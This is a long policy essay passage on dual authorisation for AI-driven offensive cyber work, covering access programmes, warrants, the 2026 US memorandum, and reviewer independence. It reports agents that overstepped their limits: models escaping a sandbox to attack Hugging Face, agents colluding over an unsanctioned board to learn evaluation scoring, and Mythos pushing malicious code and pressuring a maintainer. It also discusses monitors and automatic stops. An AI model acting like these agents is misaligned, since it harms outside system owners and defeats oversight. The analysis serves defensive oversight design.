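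An opinion article in TechRadar argues that a waiting list determines who enters a programme but not whether it is safe to connect the model to a company's systems. It recommends that customers trace every route to the model, including those used by contractors and the developer's support staff. It also recommends that one named person own the access and be able to suspend it without calling a committee. One person is enough to stop the work, but adding users or widening the uses should need a second person's approval, because the developer's review may have happened months earlier and may not have covered the new users or uses.

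### Supplying results instead of access

A developer can avoid some of these decisions by giving customers a model's results without letting them instruct it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that risk is highest when a user has direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, can have Mythos 5 search their code and suggest repairs, but can't ask it to write an exploit. A person must approve each repair before anyone applies it.

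This would suit a power company that wants to find flaws in its own software and doesn't need to employ attackers. It can't replace a penetration test, which has to show whether someone could actually break in. A list of flaws can also be harmful. Much of the world runs the same open-source software, so a user who scans it may learn how to attack other people's machines. Someone still has to check who the users are and whose code they submit, though the check can be lighter.

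### Wide access and narrow access

Policy researchers call the general strategy differential access, which means giving defenders a capability earlier, or in a fuller form, than likely attackers. They broadly agree that more dangerous capabilities should go to fewer users. They find it harder to agree on how many defenders to include, partly because the organisations that most need help are often bad at securing their accounts. For example, a small water utility may need a restricted model more than a large software company does, but be less able to use it well and prevent attackers from stealing its access.

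OpenAI has argued for wide access. Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy, told CNN that defence should not be reserved for the largest and richest companies. Gold's *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* describes how OpenAI opened its programme to vetted federal, state and local agencies. Baker also said that OpenAI should not be among the "sole determinants of who gets access to our tools". Attackers don't need to apply for access, so any defender that a developer wrongly refuses may have weaker tools than the attackers it faces.

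In June, Anthropic justified narrow access by arguing that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release of such a model. In the meantime, a narrow release gave software makers time to fix their products. Each additional customer also adds accounts that could be stolen and employees who might misuse them.

Glasswing's results support part of Anthropic's argument. Help Net Security reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, so a small group did a great deal of defensive work. But it is unclear how many of those flaws were repaired, because ETV Bharat notes that fewer than half of the organisations that reported their findings disclosed how many they had patched. The figures also don't measure how many flaws the excluded organisations would have found.

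*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) raises a different objection, that narrow access makes defence depend on a vendor's private decisions about whom to admit. It favours verified access for defenders, combined with monitoring, and gives as an example OpenAI's programme, which was by then expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. But verified access doesn't remove the dependence, because the vendor still sets the conditions and judges the applications.

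The vendor also has a commercial interest in the outcome. Axios notes that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI withhold dangerous capabilities from some users while earning money from others. A security company that sells a rival product may reasonably wonder whether the vendor will judge its application fairly. The government could approve each customer instead, but when the administration tried this in June, OpenAI objected to it as a lasting arrangement. In its April announcement, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for large cybersecurity projects of this kind. Such a body could hear appeals from refused applicants, or act as the second approver when an applicant competes with the vendor.

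The two companies' policies have moved closer since that spring. Anthropic now offers Mythos to individuals under Defense Access, with safeguards that blocked most of the attacks in Anthropic's test. OpenAI keeps GPT-6 Cyber for organisations that have passed an additional review. Both companies give many people a limited form of the capability and a few people a fuller one, and they now disagree mainly about where to draw the line between the two. Better safeguards would let a developer admit more people without relying as much on its reviewers, but it will still have to choose carefully among customers who need those safeguards removed.

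## Approving an operation against a real system

A customer with access to a restricted model still needs someone's approval to attack a particular machine with it. In a commercial test, the machine's owner can give permission. A government that wants to hack a suspect's phone or a gang's server can't ask the owner without revealing the operation, so its own officials have to approve it. Because the owner, who has the most reason to object, never hears of the operation, it matters a lot whether a second official can refuse.

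### The owner's consent

Permission makes the security firm's test of the power company legal. The main American anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed one's authorisation, as Cooper and Chertoff (2026) explain in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*. The Act separately prohibits sending a program or command that intentionally causes damage without authorisation. A tester with permission to enter a server but not to crash it could therefore commit a crime by deliberately crashing it.

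A testing firm needs the owner's permission in writing. If a power company's IT manager says "go ahead" over the telephone, the testing firm can't show later that the permission covered a particular substation, or that the manager had the authority to give it. The document should set out the scope of the test and be signed by someone with the authority to approve it for the owner.

The power company can't consent for a cloud provider that runs its email, or for a manufacturer that remotely maintains its relays. British interception law has a similar limit. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, someone may intercept traffic on a private network with the consent of a person with the right to control it, but this exception doesn't cover public networks.

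Commercial testing therefore has a kind of dual authorisation built in. The testing firm and the system's owner must both agree, and they have different things to lose. The main weakness is that owners tend to defer to the experts they hire.

### The British double lock

Before the British state hacks someone's equipment, an official must normally decide to issue a warrant, and a judge must then approve that decision, a procedure called the double lock. The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* defines this warrant as one that authorises interference with equipment to obtain communications or other information. An operation meant only to knock a gang's server offline would not fit that definition and would need another legal basis.

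The official is a minister or, for police operations, a chief officer. Under the Act, a minister must conclude that the hacking is necessary and proportionate to its aim, and that satisfactory arrangements exist for protecting the material. *Authorisations*, a guide from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees these powers, lists three purposes that can make a warrant necessary: national security, Britain's economic wellbeing, and preventing or detecting serious crime.

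The case then goes to a Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge. Under the part of the Act headed *Approval of warrants by Judicial Commissioners* (2020), the judge must review the official's conclusions that the warrant is necessary and proportionate, applying the same principles as a court would in judicial review. The review must be careful enough to comply with the Act's privacy duties.

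In judicial review, a court normally asks whether an official acted lawfully, fairly and rationally, not whether it would have made the same decision. Under that test alone, a judge might have to approve a warrant that they thought unwise. The privacy duties make the review stricter. The judge has to consider whether less intrusive means would work and whether the information is especially sensitive, such as the identity of a journalist's source. The judge also has to consider the public interest in secure telecommunications, which hacking can damage if an agency leaves a flaw unrepaired so that it can keep using it.

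Computer Weekly reported in 2018 that an advisory notice from the first Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Sir Adrian Fulford, let the judges challenge ministers on necessity and proportionality. This went further than many commentators had expected.

A judge who wants more information can ask for it, and one who refuses approval must give written reasons. The official can then ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to decide instead, unless the Commissioner was the judge who refused. A minister can't override the result, so the judge has a veto, which makes the double lock a form of dual authorisation and not just consultation.

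The minister can weigh the diplomatic consequences of an operation and the judge can assess its legality, but neither is well placed to spot a technical mistake. For example, the server an agency wants to enter might also handle a hospital's appointments. IPCO trains its judges in how agencies use each power and holds quarterly meetings on new threats and technology, so a judge may know to ask what else runs on the server. But the agency writes the application, and if it doesn't know about the hospital, its answer will be wrong.

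### Urgent warrants

An official who considers the need urgent, for instance because of an immediate threat to life, can issue a warrant without waiting for a judge's approval. The official must then inform a Judicial Commissioner, who has until the end of the third working day after the day of issue to approve or refuse the warrant. A temporary rule in 2020 extended this deadline to the ninth working day.

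If the judge refuses, the warrant lapses and nobody can renew it. The agency must stop whatever is in progress as soon as it reasonably can, and the judge may order it to destroy the material it obtained or restrict how it uses that material. Anything the agency did before the refusal remains lawful.

A refusal is more final in an urgent case than in an ordinary one, because the official can ask the Commissioner to review what the judge ordered about the material but not to reinstate the warrant. This gives officials a reason not to call a routine case urgent to start sooner.

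The judge can also authorise further hacking to stop the operation, because an agency that has left software on a machine may have to go back in to remove it.

An AI agent can do a lot in three working days. If a minister issues an urgent warrant on a Friday, the judge has until the end of Wednesday to review it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against AISI's simulated company network took 15.4 hours, so the model could complete seven such runs in a row before the deadline. The judge could still order copied files destroyed, but couldn't reverse damage to a machine that the agent had entered by mistake.

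### The American memorandum of August 2026

On 12 August 2026 President Trump ordered a programme under which private American companies will hack foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. The memorandum that sets it up, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026), covers surveillance operations, which secretly collect information, and effects operations, which disrupt or destroy systems or data.

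Each company signs a contract with either the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security. The companies can propose targets themselves. For example, a company might make a commercial agreement with a bank, receive information about a gang that attacked the bank, and use it to propose an operation. The company would submit the proposal to the National Coordination Center, which runs the programme.

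Two executive directors, one from each department, oversee the programme. They may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. Cooper and Chertoff point out that the memorandum doesn't settle whether anyone else may approve such an operation. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the memorandum also contains nothing on how to assess lesser harms, such as disruption that spreads through a cloud service to organisations unrelated to the target.

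Government approval also matters legally. The programme seems to rely on an exemption in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for lawfully authorised investigative, protective or intelligence work by law enforcement agencies. Cooper and Chertoff note that no court has squarely decided whether the exemption protects a private company working for such an agency. IST's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) summarises a webinar in which Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said that companies are protected only if they follow the government's directions without any discretion of their own.

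### Does either director have a veto?

The memorandum's wording is ambiguous. One passage authorises each director to approve operations by their own department's personnel "after coordination with each other", which is a weaker requirement than agreement. Suppose a company working for Homeland Security wants to disable a gang's server, and the Justice director objects because prosecutors are about to charge the gang's leader and need the server running. Once the Homeland Security director has heard the objection, the two have arguably coordinated, and the passage does not prevent the Homeland Security director from approving the operation anyway.

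Another passage requires the directors to write procedures under which they "review every cyber operations package and provide written approval" before a company acts. If this means that both must sign, the Justice director can block an operation by not signing. But the plural may mean only that each director signs for one department, just as a rule that head teachers must approve every school trip doesn't require every head teacher to approve each trip.

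The passage on coordination is probably the better guide, because it gives each director authority over one department's operations, which would have little point if both had to approve everything. Cooper and Chertoff likewise describe the requirement as approval by "the director", in the singular. However, the coordination passage refers to the departments' "personnel", which doesn't obviously include a contractor's employees, so whoever writes the procedures could defend either reading. On the more likely reading, neither director can veto the other's operations, and the second director is only consulted.

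Each director seems to have a veto over the rules, because the two must establish "consensus" operating procedures and no operation may go ahead unless it complies with them. The directors could use those procedures to require both signatures. The memorandum has a classified annex on the programme's workflow, which may already settle whether both must sign.

The procedures must provide for deconfliction with the State Department, the Treasury, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Deconfliction means checking that one operation won't disrupt another, and the public text doesn't give any of these agencies a veto. An operation needs a court's authorisation only where the Constitution, federal law or international law requires it, whereas ordinary British warrants need a judge's approval. Cooper and Chertoff write that when American law enforcement has dismantled criminal networks, it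 has usually had a court's authorisation, foreign partners, or both.

Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), the think tank that held the webinar, doubted that the design could deliver both speed and coordination. Giving companies more freedom makes them more likely to spoil a government operation, while the checks that prevent this take up the time the freedom was supposed to save. He wanted more operations, but didn't want a company to expose a Justice Department case just before an indictment.

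### Who is at the other end

The most important fact in an approval package is often who controls the target. The programme covers only foreign groups that are neither part of a foreign government nor wholly directed by one. Under the memorandum, officials are to assume that a group qualifies unless clear intelligence shows otherwise, so a lack of evidence of government control favours approval.

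That default could lead to a serious mistake. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes groups that states fund, direct or coerce to varying degrees, and government hackers who commit crimes in their spare time. Telling them apart could take months, and the chance to act may be gone by then. If both directors rely on the default, they would make the same mistake about a group that secretly works for Russia.

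The company proposing the operation may also have supplied the evidence for it. Jason Kikta, another IST panellist, called it "farcical" to think that private companies would identify attackers better than the National Security Agency. If the company earns money from each operation, it also has a commercial reason to find targets, but the government has not explained how it will pay.

CSIS recommends that the government draw up a list of permitted targets and share the intelligence behind it with the companies. This would separate the duties more clearly, with officials deciding whom companies may attack and companies proposing only how. The list would also save time, because officials could do the slow work of identifying targets before anyone proposed an operation.

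### The procedures due in October

The directors had 60 days, until 11 October 2026, to establish the operating procedures. Four days later, *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the administration was still laying the groundwork and had not resolved how to pay companies or protect them. There was still no sign of published procedures in early December.

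The procedures may exist but be classified or unpublished. If they don't exist, the programme can't approve any operations, because the memorandum forbids approving any that don't comply with them. In either case, outsiders can't tell whether the directors have chosen to require one signature or two.

The same coordination centre did open a different scheme in November. Companies in its Threat Disruption Center can pause victims' payments, take down malicious websites and ban scammers' accounts, as Help Net Security's *US enlists private firms to cut scammers off from victims’ cash* (2026) explains. They act under their own terms of service without breaking into anyone's computers, so they don't need the two directors' approval.

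### Military operations

American offensive cyber operations have traditionally come under Title 10 of the US Code, which governs the military, or Title 50, which covers intelligence. A 2018 order, National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, gave the defense secretary key powers over time-sensitive military operations, according to the Hudson Institute's *NSPM-13 and the Future of Cyber Warfare* (2022).

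That order replaced Presidential Policy Directive 20, under which cyber operations went through what Cooper and Chertoff call a robust process of deconfliction between agencies. The first Trump administration made the change so that commanders could act more freely. Commanders may have good reason to want that freedom, since a target can move to another server while agencies are still consulting each other.

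But some mistakes can be noticed only by another agency. If an intelligence service has been secretly reading the messages on a server, a military unit that destroys the server may also cut off that intelligence. A second approver in the same unit could miss this however carefully they studied the plan. The August memorandum restores some of the coordination between agencies, at least for private companies, which know even less than the military about what else the government is doing.

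These rules increasingly concern AI. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, an article on the new programme, notes that the Pentagon reached agreements with eight AI companies in May to make their models and other tools available on classified systems. It also cites reports in June that Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency deploy Mythos for offensive operations.

### Certifying the AI system as well as the operation

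The August memorandum neither mentions AI agents nor excludes them. Just Security expects the administration to be open to companies using them. It proposes that before an AI system takes part, senior officials certify its fitness and political leaders certify that using it is appropriate. Congressional committees would learn of each decision, including refusals, and the reasons for it.

The article does not define fitness and appropriateness, but the distinction is useful. A system might reliably stay within its limits in tests but still be a bad choice for attacking a gang with allies in a foreign army. Or the government might have an excellent reason to use a system that sometimes attacks the wrong machine. If officials had to certify both at once, they might let a strong case on one make up for a weak case on the other.

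If both certificates are compulsory, either group can stop the system from being used, but they don't check each other's work. If the officials responsible for fitness accept a flawed test, the political leaders probably won't notice, because they are considering a different question. The fitness certificate might therefore need two technical reviewers. Congress could question a decision but not block it.

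Certifying a system can't replace approving each operation, because a certified agent can still receive the wrong list of addresses. Just Security therefore also calls for a narrower set of targets, live monitoring, a way to shut the agent down, and logs that nobody can alter. It recommends that evaluators first test the systems on realistic simulated networks.

### What changes when an agent does the work

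A human tester who expects a billing server and finds a hospital's patient records can stop and call someone. An AI agent might not, and it may have taken many more steps before anyone checks its work. Approvers can approve each action, a scope with automatic stops, or only the goal.

| | Each action | Scope with automatic stops | Goal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people approve | Every command before it runs | Targets, methods, time and limits | The result they want |
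| Speed once work starts | As slow as the reviewers | As fast as the agent, until it reaches a limit | As fast as the agent |
| What people know when they approve | The exact next step | Where the agent may go and what it may do there | Why they are using it |
| What they can't know | How later steps will combine with this one | The agent's route within the limits | Which systems it will attack, or how |

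Approving each action separately soon becomes impractical as the number of actions grows, though it may seem safest. Suppose the agent in the power company's test would take 2,000 actions during its six-hour window, and a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each. The review alone would take almost 17 hours. Even if the agent needed no time, the reviewer could review only 720 actions by 04:00. Having two people approve each action doubles the total reviewer time, even if they work simultaneously.

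The reviewer may not learn much from a single action. A command to copy a file can be harmless or disastrous, depending on what is in the file and where the copy goes. Someone reviewing the 900th command would need to remember much of the previous 899 to know what the agent was trying to do. Approving actions one at a time works best for a few actions that are rare, easy to understand and hard to reverse.

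Approvers can study a scope for days before the test and check the addresses against the owner's records. But they don't know which route the agent will take, so they depend on the automatic stops. These have to operate outside the agent, because the agent can disregard an instruction to stay on the listed machines. A firewall can block its traffic to every other machine regardless.

Software can easily enforce limits on addresses, hours and the amount of data that leaves the network, but a rule that the agent read no more private correspondence than it needs is harder to automate. For rules like that, the approvers need a person watching the test or a scope that excludes the mail server.

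Stopping an agent halfway through changing a server can do harm. The British rule that lets a judge authorise further interference to end an operation is a useful model. The approvers can decide beforehand what the agent or a human tester may do to put the server back in order. Otherwise the testers have to choose between leaving it broken and going beyond their permission.

Approving only the goal gives the agent the most freedom and the approvers the least information. If the goal is to disrupt a ransomware gang, the agent has to decide which servers belong to the gang, which experts can find difficult even with months to investigate. Two people may carefully review and approve the goal without approving an attack on any particular machine.

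British law allows warrants of different breadth. IPCO's *Useful Definitions* describes two types of thematic warrant, which cover more than one subject. The first names or describes every subject individually, and a police force that wants to add another needs a judge's approval first, or afterwards if the change is urgent. The second is for cases in which naming everyone isn't reasonably practicable, and the authority doesn't have to modify the warrant for each new subject. Someone must then decide who fits the warrant's description. If an AI agent decides, it is doing a job the approvers may have expected a trained investigator to do.

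### Why companies may want broad approvals

How an approval describes the work also affects who pays when the work goes wrong. Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack*, a law firm's briefing on the August memorandum, warns that AI tools will quickly outpace human oversight and may exceed what the government approved. The company could then face lawsuits or lose its bond, a deposit of at least $1 million that the departments can require. Cooper and Chertoff add that an agent that bypasses its limits is, by definition, operating outside government supervision. They also cite a recent Supreme Court decision, *Hencely v. Fluor Corporation*, under which contractors can't claim the government's immunity for conduct it did not specifically order or authorise.

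A company has a reason to ask for the broadest scope it can get, since an agent is less likely to exceed broad limits. The owners of nearby systems are better off with a narrow scope, which makes a formal breach of the limits more likely but gives the agent fewer machines to damage. A director who approves a vague package to protect a contractor from legal action shifts the risk to those owners.

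An approval that names only a goal might not even protect the company. If the government approved "disrupting" a gang, and the agent disabled a server that the gang shared with a school, a court could reasonably ask whether anyone had authorised disabling that server. A package listing the server would at least show that two officials had the chance to find out about the school.

The memorandum requires a company that discovers it has exceeded the approved limits to stop the operation and notify the coordination centre immediately. This helps when people are watching the operation, but a company using an agent may not discover the breach until someone reads the logs the next morning. Meeting the duty to stop therefore requires software that can detect a breach and halt the agent automatically.

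### The power company's test again

For the office network, the security firm's manager and the power company's control engineer should both approve the scope of the operation. They can list the permitted addresses and methods, limit the run to between 22:00 and 04:00, and put the agent behind a firewall that blocks everything else. A monitoring program can end the run if the agent keeps trying a blocked address, if too much data leaves the network, or if the monitoring itself fails. The control room can also end the run by telephone.

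The agent can also keep working while people consider an exception. If it finds an unlisted server at midnight, the firewall blocks the connection, and the agent continues with the machines it already has permission to test. The two approvers can look up the server's owner the next day and decide whether to add the server to a later test.

The equipment that opens and closes breakers needs a different rule. The example's scope bars the agent from sending anything to it, which seems right for the first test. If the power company later wants that equipment tested, the agent can work on a copy in a laboratory. For any step that must be done on the live equipment, the agent should propose the step and wait until both the control engineer and a tester approve it. These steps should be few enough for people to examine each one properly, and the engineer can tell what a command would do to a relay.

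Approving only the goal of an operation would be reckless here. If an agent were told to find out whether an attacker could cut off a town's electricity, the most convincing proof would be to cut it off. A human tester would almost certainly understand that the customer wanted a report without an actual blackout, but an approver shouldn't risk the town's electricity by assuming that an agent would understand this too.

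Even an agent that rarely exceeds its limits needs the firewall. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Cyber exceeded its limits in 0.07% of graded runs. If real tests carried the same risk and were independent of each other, a firm running 100 tests a year would have about a 7% chance of at least one breach. Approvers can accept that risk more easily if the firewall blocks the connection in most breaches.

### The tests that reached real systems

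In the summer of 2026, AI agents being tested at several organisations broke into or attacked outside systems that nobody had meant them to touch. The people who approved the tests had not approved attacks on real targets. Requiring a second person to approve the plan would have helped much more in some of these cases than in others.

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, although the company had tried to contain them in a sandbox, a sealed environment for running software. According to Just Security, the models were pursuing a narrow evaluation task and used previously unknown flaws. METR, an independent evaluator, found in its August 2026 report *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, it seems mainly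 to learn how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation.

A second approver would have read in the plan that the environment was sealed, and might well have approved the operation. Inspecting the environment would have been more useful, but even an inspector can't find every flaw that a very capable model might. An automatic stop was probably the best chance of limiting the damage. Agents in isolation have no reason to exchange messages, so a monitor could have halted the run at the first sign of communication, without having to recognise an attack.

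Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that the tests were simulated, but a misconfiguration had given the models access to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

An approver who had read the same description as the models would have had the same false information. Checking the connection directly, by trying to reach an outside website from inside the test environment, could have revealed the mistake in a minute, before any model started. The person doing this check needed the authority to stop the experiment from starting, but not to judge whether it was worthwhile.

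A second approver of the plan might have helped most in the incident at the UK AI Security Institute. During a July test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026) says no harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, published the same month, the model had internet access during the test and its cyber safeguards were off.

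An approver could have seen both settings in an approval package. Either might be reasonable alone, since some tests need the internet and others need a model without safeguards. Together they left little except the model's own judgement to keep it out of other people's computers. A reviewer could have required a list of permitted sites, or a copy of the software project in place of the real one.

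The institute also replayed the scenario to see whether better information would have restrained the model. Telling it that the target was a real person unconnected with the test did not lower the rate of attacks, although the model's answers to separate questions often described attacking as harmful. Testers should still tell a model the truth about its surroundings, but they can't rely on that to prevent an attack.

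Anthropic later suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, as it announced in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). That removes the need to trust an approver's reading of each test, provided someone checks that the connection is off. The security firm can't do the same, because the power company is paying it to test a live network. Before 22:00, someone who did not configure the firewall should use the agent's machine to try to reach a harmless computer that is not on the list. If the connection works, the test should not start, even though both approvals are valid.

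## Choosing reviewers and making them independent

The person who checks the firewall before 22:00 has to be willing to report that a connection got through, even though the report will cancel a test that many people want. The plan's two approvers need the same willingness. Reviewers are independent when they are free from the requester's incentives, authority and framing of the facts. Organisations often call reviewers independent because they work in another department, but this is weak evidence. Independence is easier to judge when an organisation breaks it into questions that an auditor could answer from records.

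### What an auditor could check

A reviewer's contract shows who appoints them, who pays them and who can dismiss them. A reviewer is not independent if the lead tester chose them or if their bonus depends on the test going ahead. Letting the requester's boss choose, pay and dismiss the reviewer doesn't help if the boss also wants the request approved. Company officers who approve releases present the same problem. A fixed term, with dismissal only for stated reasons, protects independence better, though a reviewer who hopes for a second term still has a reason to please whoever decides on reappointment.

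The approval package shows whether the reviewer saw raw evidence or the requester's summary of it. If the raw evidence consists of thousands of pages of logs, the reviewer will rely on the summary anyway. A workable compromise is to supply both and let the reviewer choose which parts of the summary to check against the raw evidence.

Reviewers with different knowledge should talk to each other, but only after each has recorded a first judgement. The software should keep that judgement even if the reviewer later changes it. The times in the log show whether each reviewer reached a first judgement before hearing the other's.

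What happened to past refusals shows whether managers can quietly overrule a reviewer. A requester may refile a refused request under another name, or a manager may pass it to a more accommodating reviewer. If eight of the last ten refused requests came back within a week and went to a different reviewer, the refusals had little effect. An organisation may need a way to correct mistaken refusals, but whoever overturns one should sign for it, and someone outside the requester's chain of command should be told.

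### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on who should choose and pay a reviewer comes from factory audits. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment in which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this arrangement.

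Gujarat already had rules against cheating. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

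The experiment covered 473 plants, and about half of them, selected at random, entered a new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

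Under the old system, auditors reported that about 85% of readings were within the legal limit, but these back-checks found that 56% were. The gap of 29 percentage points was made up of false reports of compliance. Many auditors chose figures that would not attract attention. For airborne particles, 73% of their readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the back-check readings.

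The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29 percentage points to about 5. The plants also polluted less, mainly because the dirtiest ones, which faced the harshest penalties, cleaned up. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more truthfully on the plants that did not pay it, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest auditors.

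The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, and Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support each other. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the measurements, and back-checks are less effective if an auditor still needs a reputation for leniency to win work. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing.

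### What carries over to AI

An AI developer that hires an outside evaluator is like a Gujarat plant under the old system, because the evaluator knows it may lose the next contract if its report is harsh. Developers could instead pay into a common fund whose managers assign the evaluators and pay them enough to do the work properly. A second evaluator could rerun some of the tests. Reruns would work well for a fixed task, such as taking over a simulated network, and less well for a judgement that a model is safe to release.

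Reviewing a sample of decisions a second time is best suited to access decisions, because a developer makes many of them. A separate team could vet one in five approved customers again, calling the references and checking the company register, and compare its findings with the original reviewer's. Release decisions come only a few times a year, so a 20% sample might contain one case or none.

A pollution reading can also be checked with another instrument ten days later. But if a reviewer approves an AI agent's test and nothing goes wrong, the approval may have been sound or lucky, so a bonus for accuracy would partly reward luck. A bonus for each refusal would be worse, since it would reward the reviewer for blocking legitimate work.

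Random assignment also requires enough reviewers to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, whereas few organisations can evaluate an AI agent's hacking skills, and those that can often need the developer's cooperation to access its models. The remaining errors also matter more for AI. If one in five false pollution reports remains after the reform, a river stays dirty for another season, but a single false report about a dangerous model could lead a developer to publish the model's weights.

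### Can two officials resist a bribe better than one?

Even a reviewer with a fair salary and a secure job might take a bribe. Anti-corruption bodies often recommend a form of dual authorisation called the "four-eyes principle", on the assumption that two people are harder to corrupt than one.

*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested the assumption with 192 participants at the University of Munich. One player could offer a bribe to another acting as an official. An official who accepted then chose whether to return the favour. Doing so earned the briber 16 units of play money, cost the official 4 and took 24 from outsiders. In some versions two officials decided together, and either could veto the deal. The same people played together for ten rounds.

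Officials who decided alone completed 25% of the possible corrupt deals. Pairs completed 42% when they split the bribe and 47% when each received the full bribe. If two officials had decided independently, each with a 25% chance of agreeing, they would have completed only about 6% of the deals.

Much of the difference comes from how the pairs reached their decisions. The two officials chose separately, then saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. An honest official could block the deal by continuing to refuse, but when the first choices differed, the pair still returned the favour in 73% of cases with full bribes and 53% with split ones. In their messages, arguments about future profit far outnumbered arguments about the harm to outsiders.

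*Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015) likewise found more corruption among groups than among individuals in a study of China and Germany. *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) put the second person on the briber's side instead. This made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when people played repeatedly. The set-up is closer to requiring two people at a company to support its application for a restricted model than to requiring two people to review the application.

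Schikora's laboratory game shows that a veto offers little protection if its holder can be persuaded not to use it. It doesn't establish that a second approver would make an AI company more corrupt, because participants played for a few euros and didn't risk prison or their careers. The game also had no police and no way to report a corrupt partner, and it rewarded players who learned to trust each other. A real official might well turn in a colleague who suggested taking a bribe.

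Besides hiding the first votes, an organisation can restrict how reviewers resolve a disagreement. If one reviewer refuses, discussion should lead to approval only when the requester changes the package or that reviewer writes down which new fact changed their mind. The value of the contract would not count as such a fact.

### Rotation and random pairing

People who deal with each other for years learn whom they can trust. Bribers need that knowledge too, and rotating staff disrupts it. Abbink (*Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*) compared fixed pairs of bribers and officials with pairs that changed at random every round, and found that changing the pairs reduced both the bribes and the harmful decisions that resulted. In a similar experiment by Fišar, Krčál and colleagues (2019), rotation didn't stop firms from offering bribes, but officials accepted a smaller share of them.

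Partial rotation of reviewers may not be enough to keep them independent. *Improving Truthful Reporting of Polluting Firms by Rotating Inspectors* (Shen, Betz and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which a polluting firm, a private verifier and a public official could all profit from a false report. Complete rotation made the firms and verifiers more truthful, but incomplete rotation did not, and no form of rotation changed how the officials behaved.

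These experiments varied which counterpart each official faced, but not which officials worked together. Both relationships matter under dual authorisation, so an organisation should vary which approvers a requester faces and which approvers work as a pair. A 2003 declaration by members of the World Customs Organisation, quoted in U4's *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption*, similarly recommends that customs services separate functions, rotate assignments and allocate examinations at random.

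Suppose a company has six approvers, two of whom would approve anything for the lead tester. If the tester can choose the reviewers, those two will receive every request. If software draws two names at random, the tester has a 1 in 15 chance (about 7%) of getting both. But a tester who can withdraw and refile a request gets a new draw each time, and the chance of getting both at least once in ten draws is about 50%. A refiled request should therefore go back to its original reviewers.

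Rotation also loses knowledge. An engineer who has worked with a substation for ten years may notice a wrong address that a newcomer would miss, so it makes sense to keep that engineer and change the other reviewer. Rotation can't replace the other protections. Gujarat rotated its auditors through a three-year limit, but false reports were common as long as the plants chose and paid their auditors.

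### Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner

The judges who work under the Investigatory Powers Commissioner can veto British hacking warrants, but they depend on the government for money and on the agencies for facts. The *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) describes difficulties with both.

The Home Office funds the Commissioner, although the home secretary is one of the ministers whose warrants the judges review. By law, the home secretary must consult the Commissioner and then provide the staff, premises and equipment that the home secretary considers necessary. The Treasury must approve staff numbers. For 2025/26 the home secretary allocated £15.31 million, about 4% less than the year before.

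In October 2024 the Commissioner had already reduced the number of judges from 15 to 13 and their commitment from 90 days a year to 80, which cut their total available time by 23%, from 1,350 days a year to 1,040. The Commissioner accepted these changes after an internal review that looked partly at cost, and expected no loss of service in authorising warrants. But since 2017 the office has taken on several new duties without extra money, including overseeing how GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, makes decisions about vulnerabilities in technology.

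IPCO warns that further cuts could make its inspections rarer or shallower. A minister who resented refusals could weaken the reviews by cutting the budget, without overruling any judge, though nothing suggests that the home secretary reduced it to get easier approvals. Parliament could make such interference harder by fixing the budget for several years at a time.

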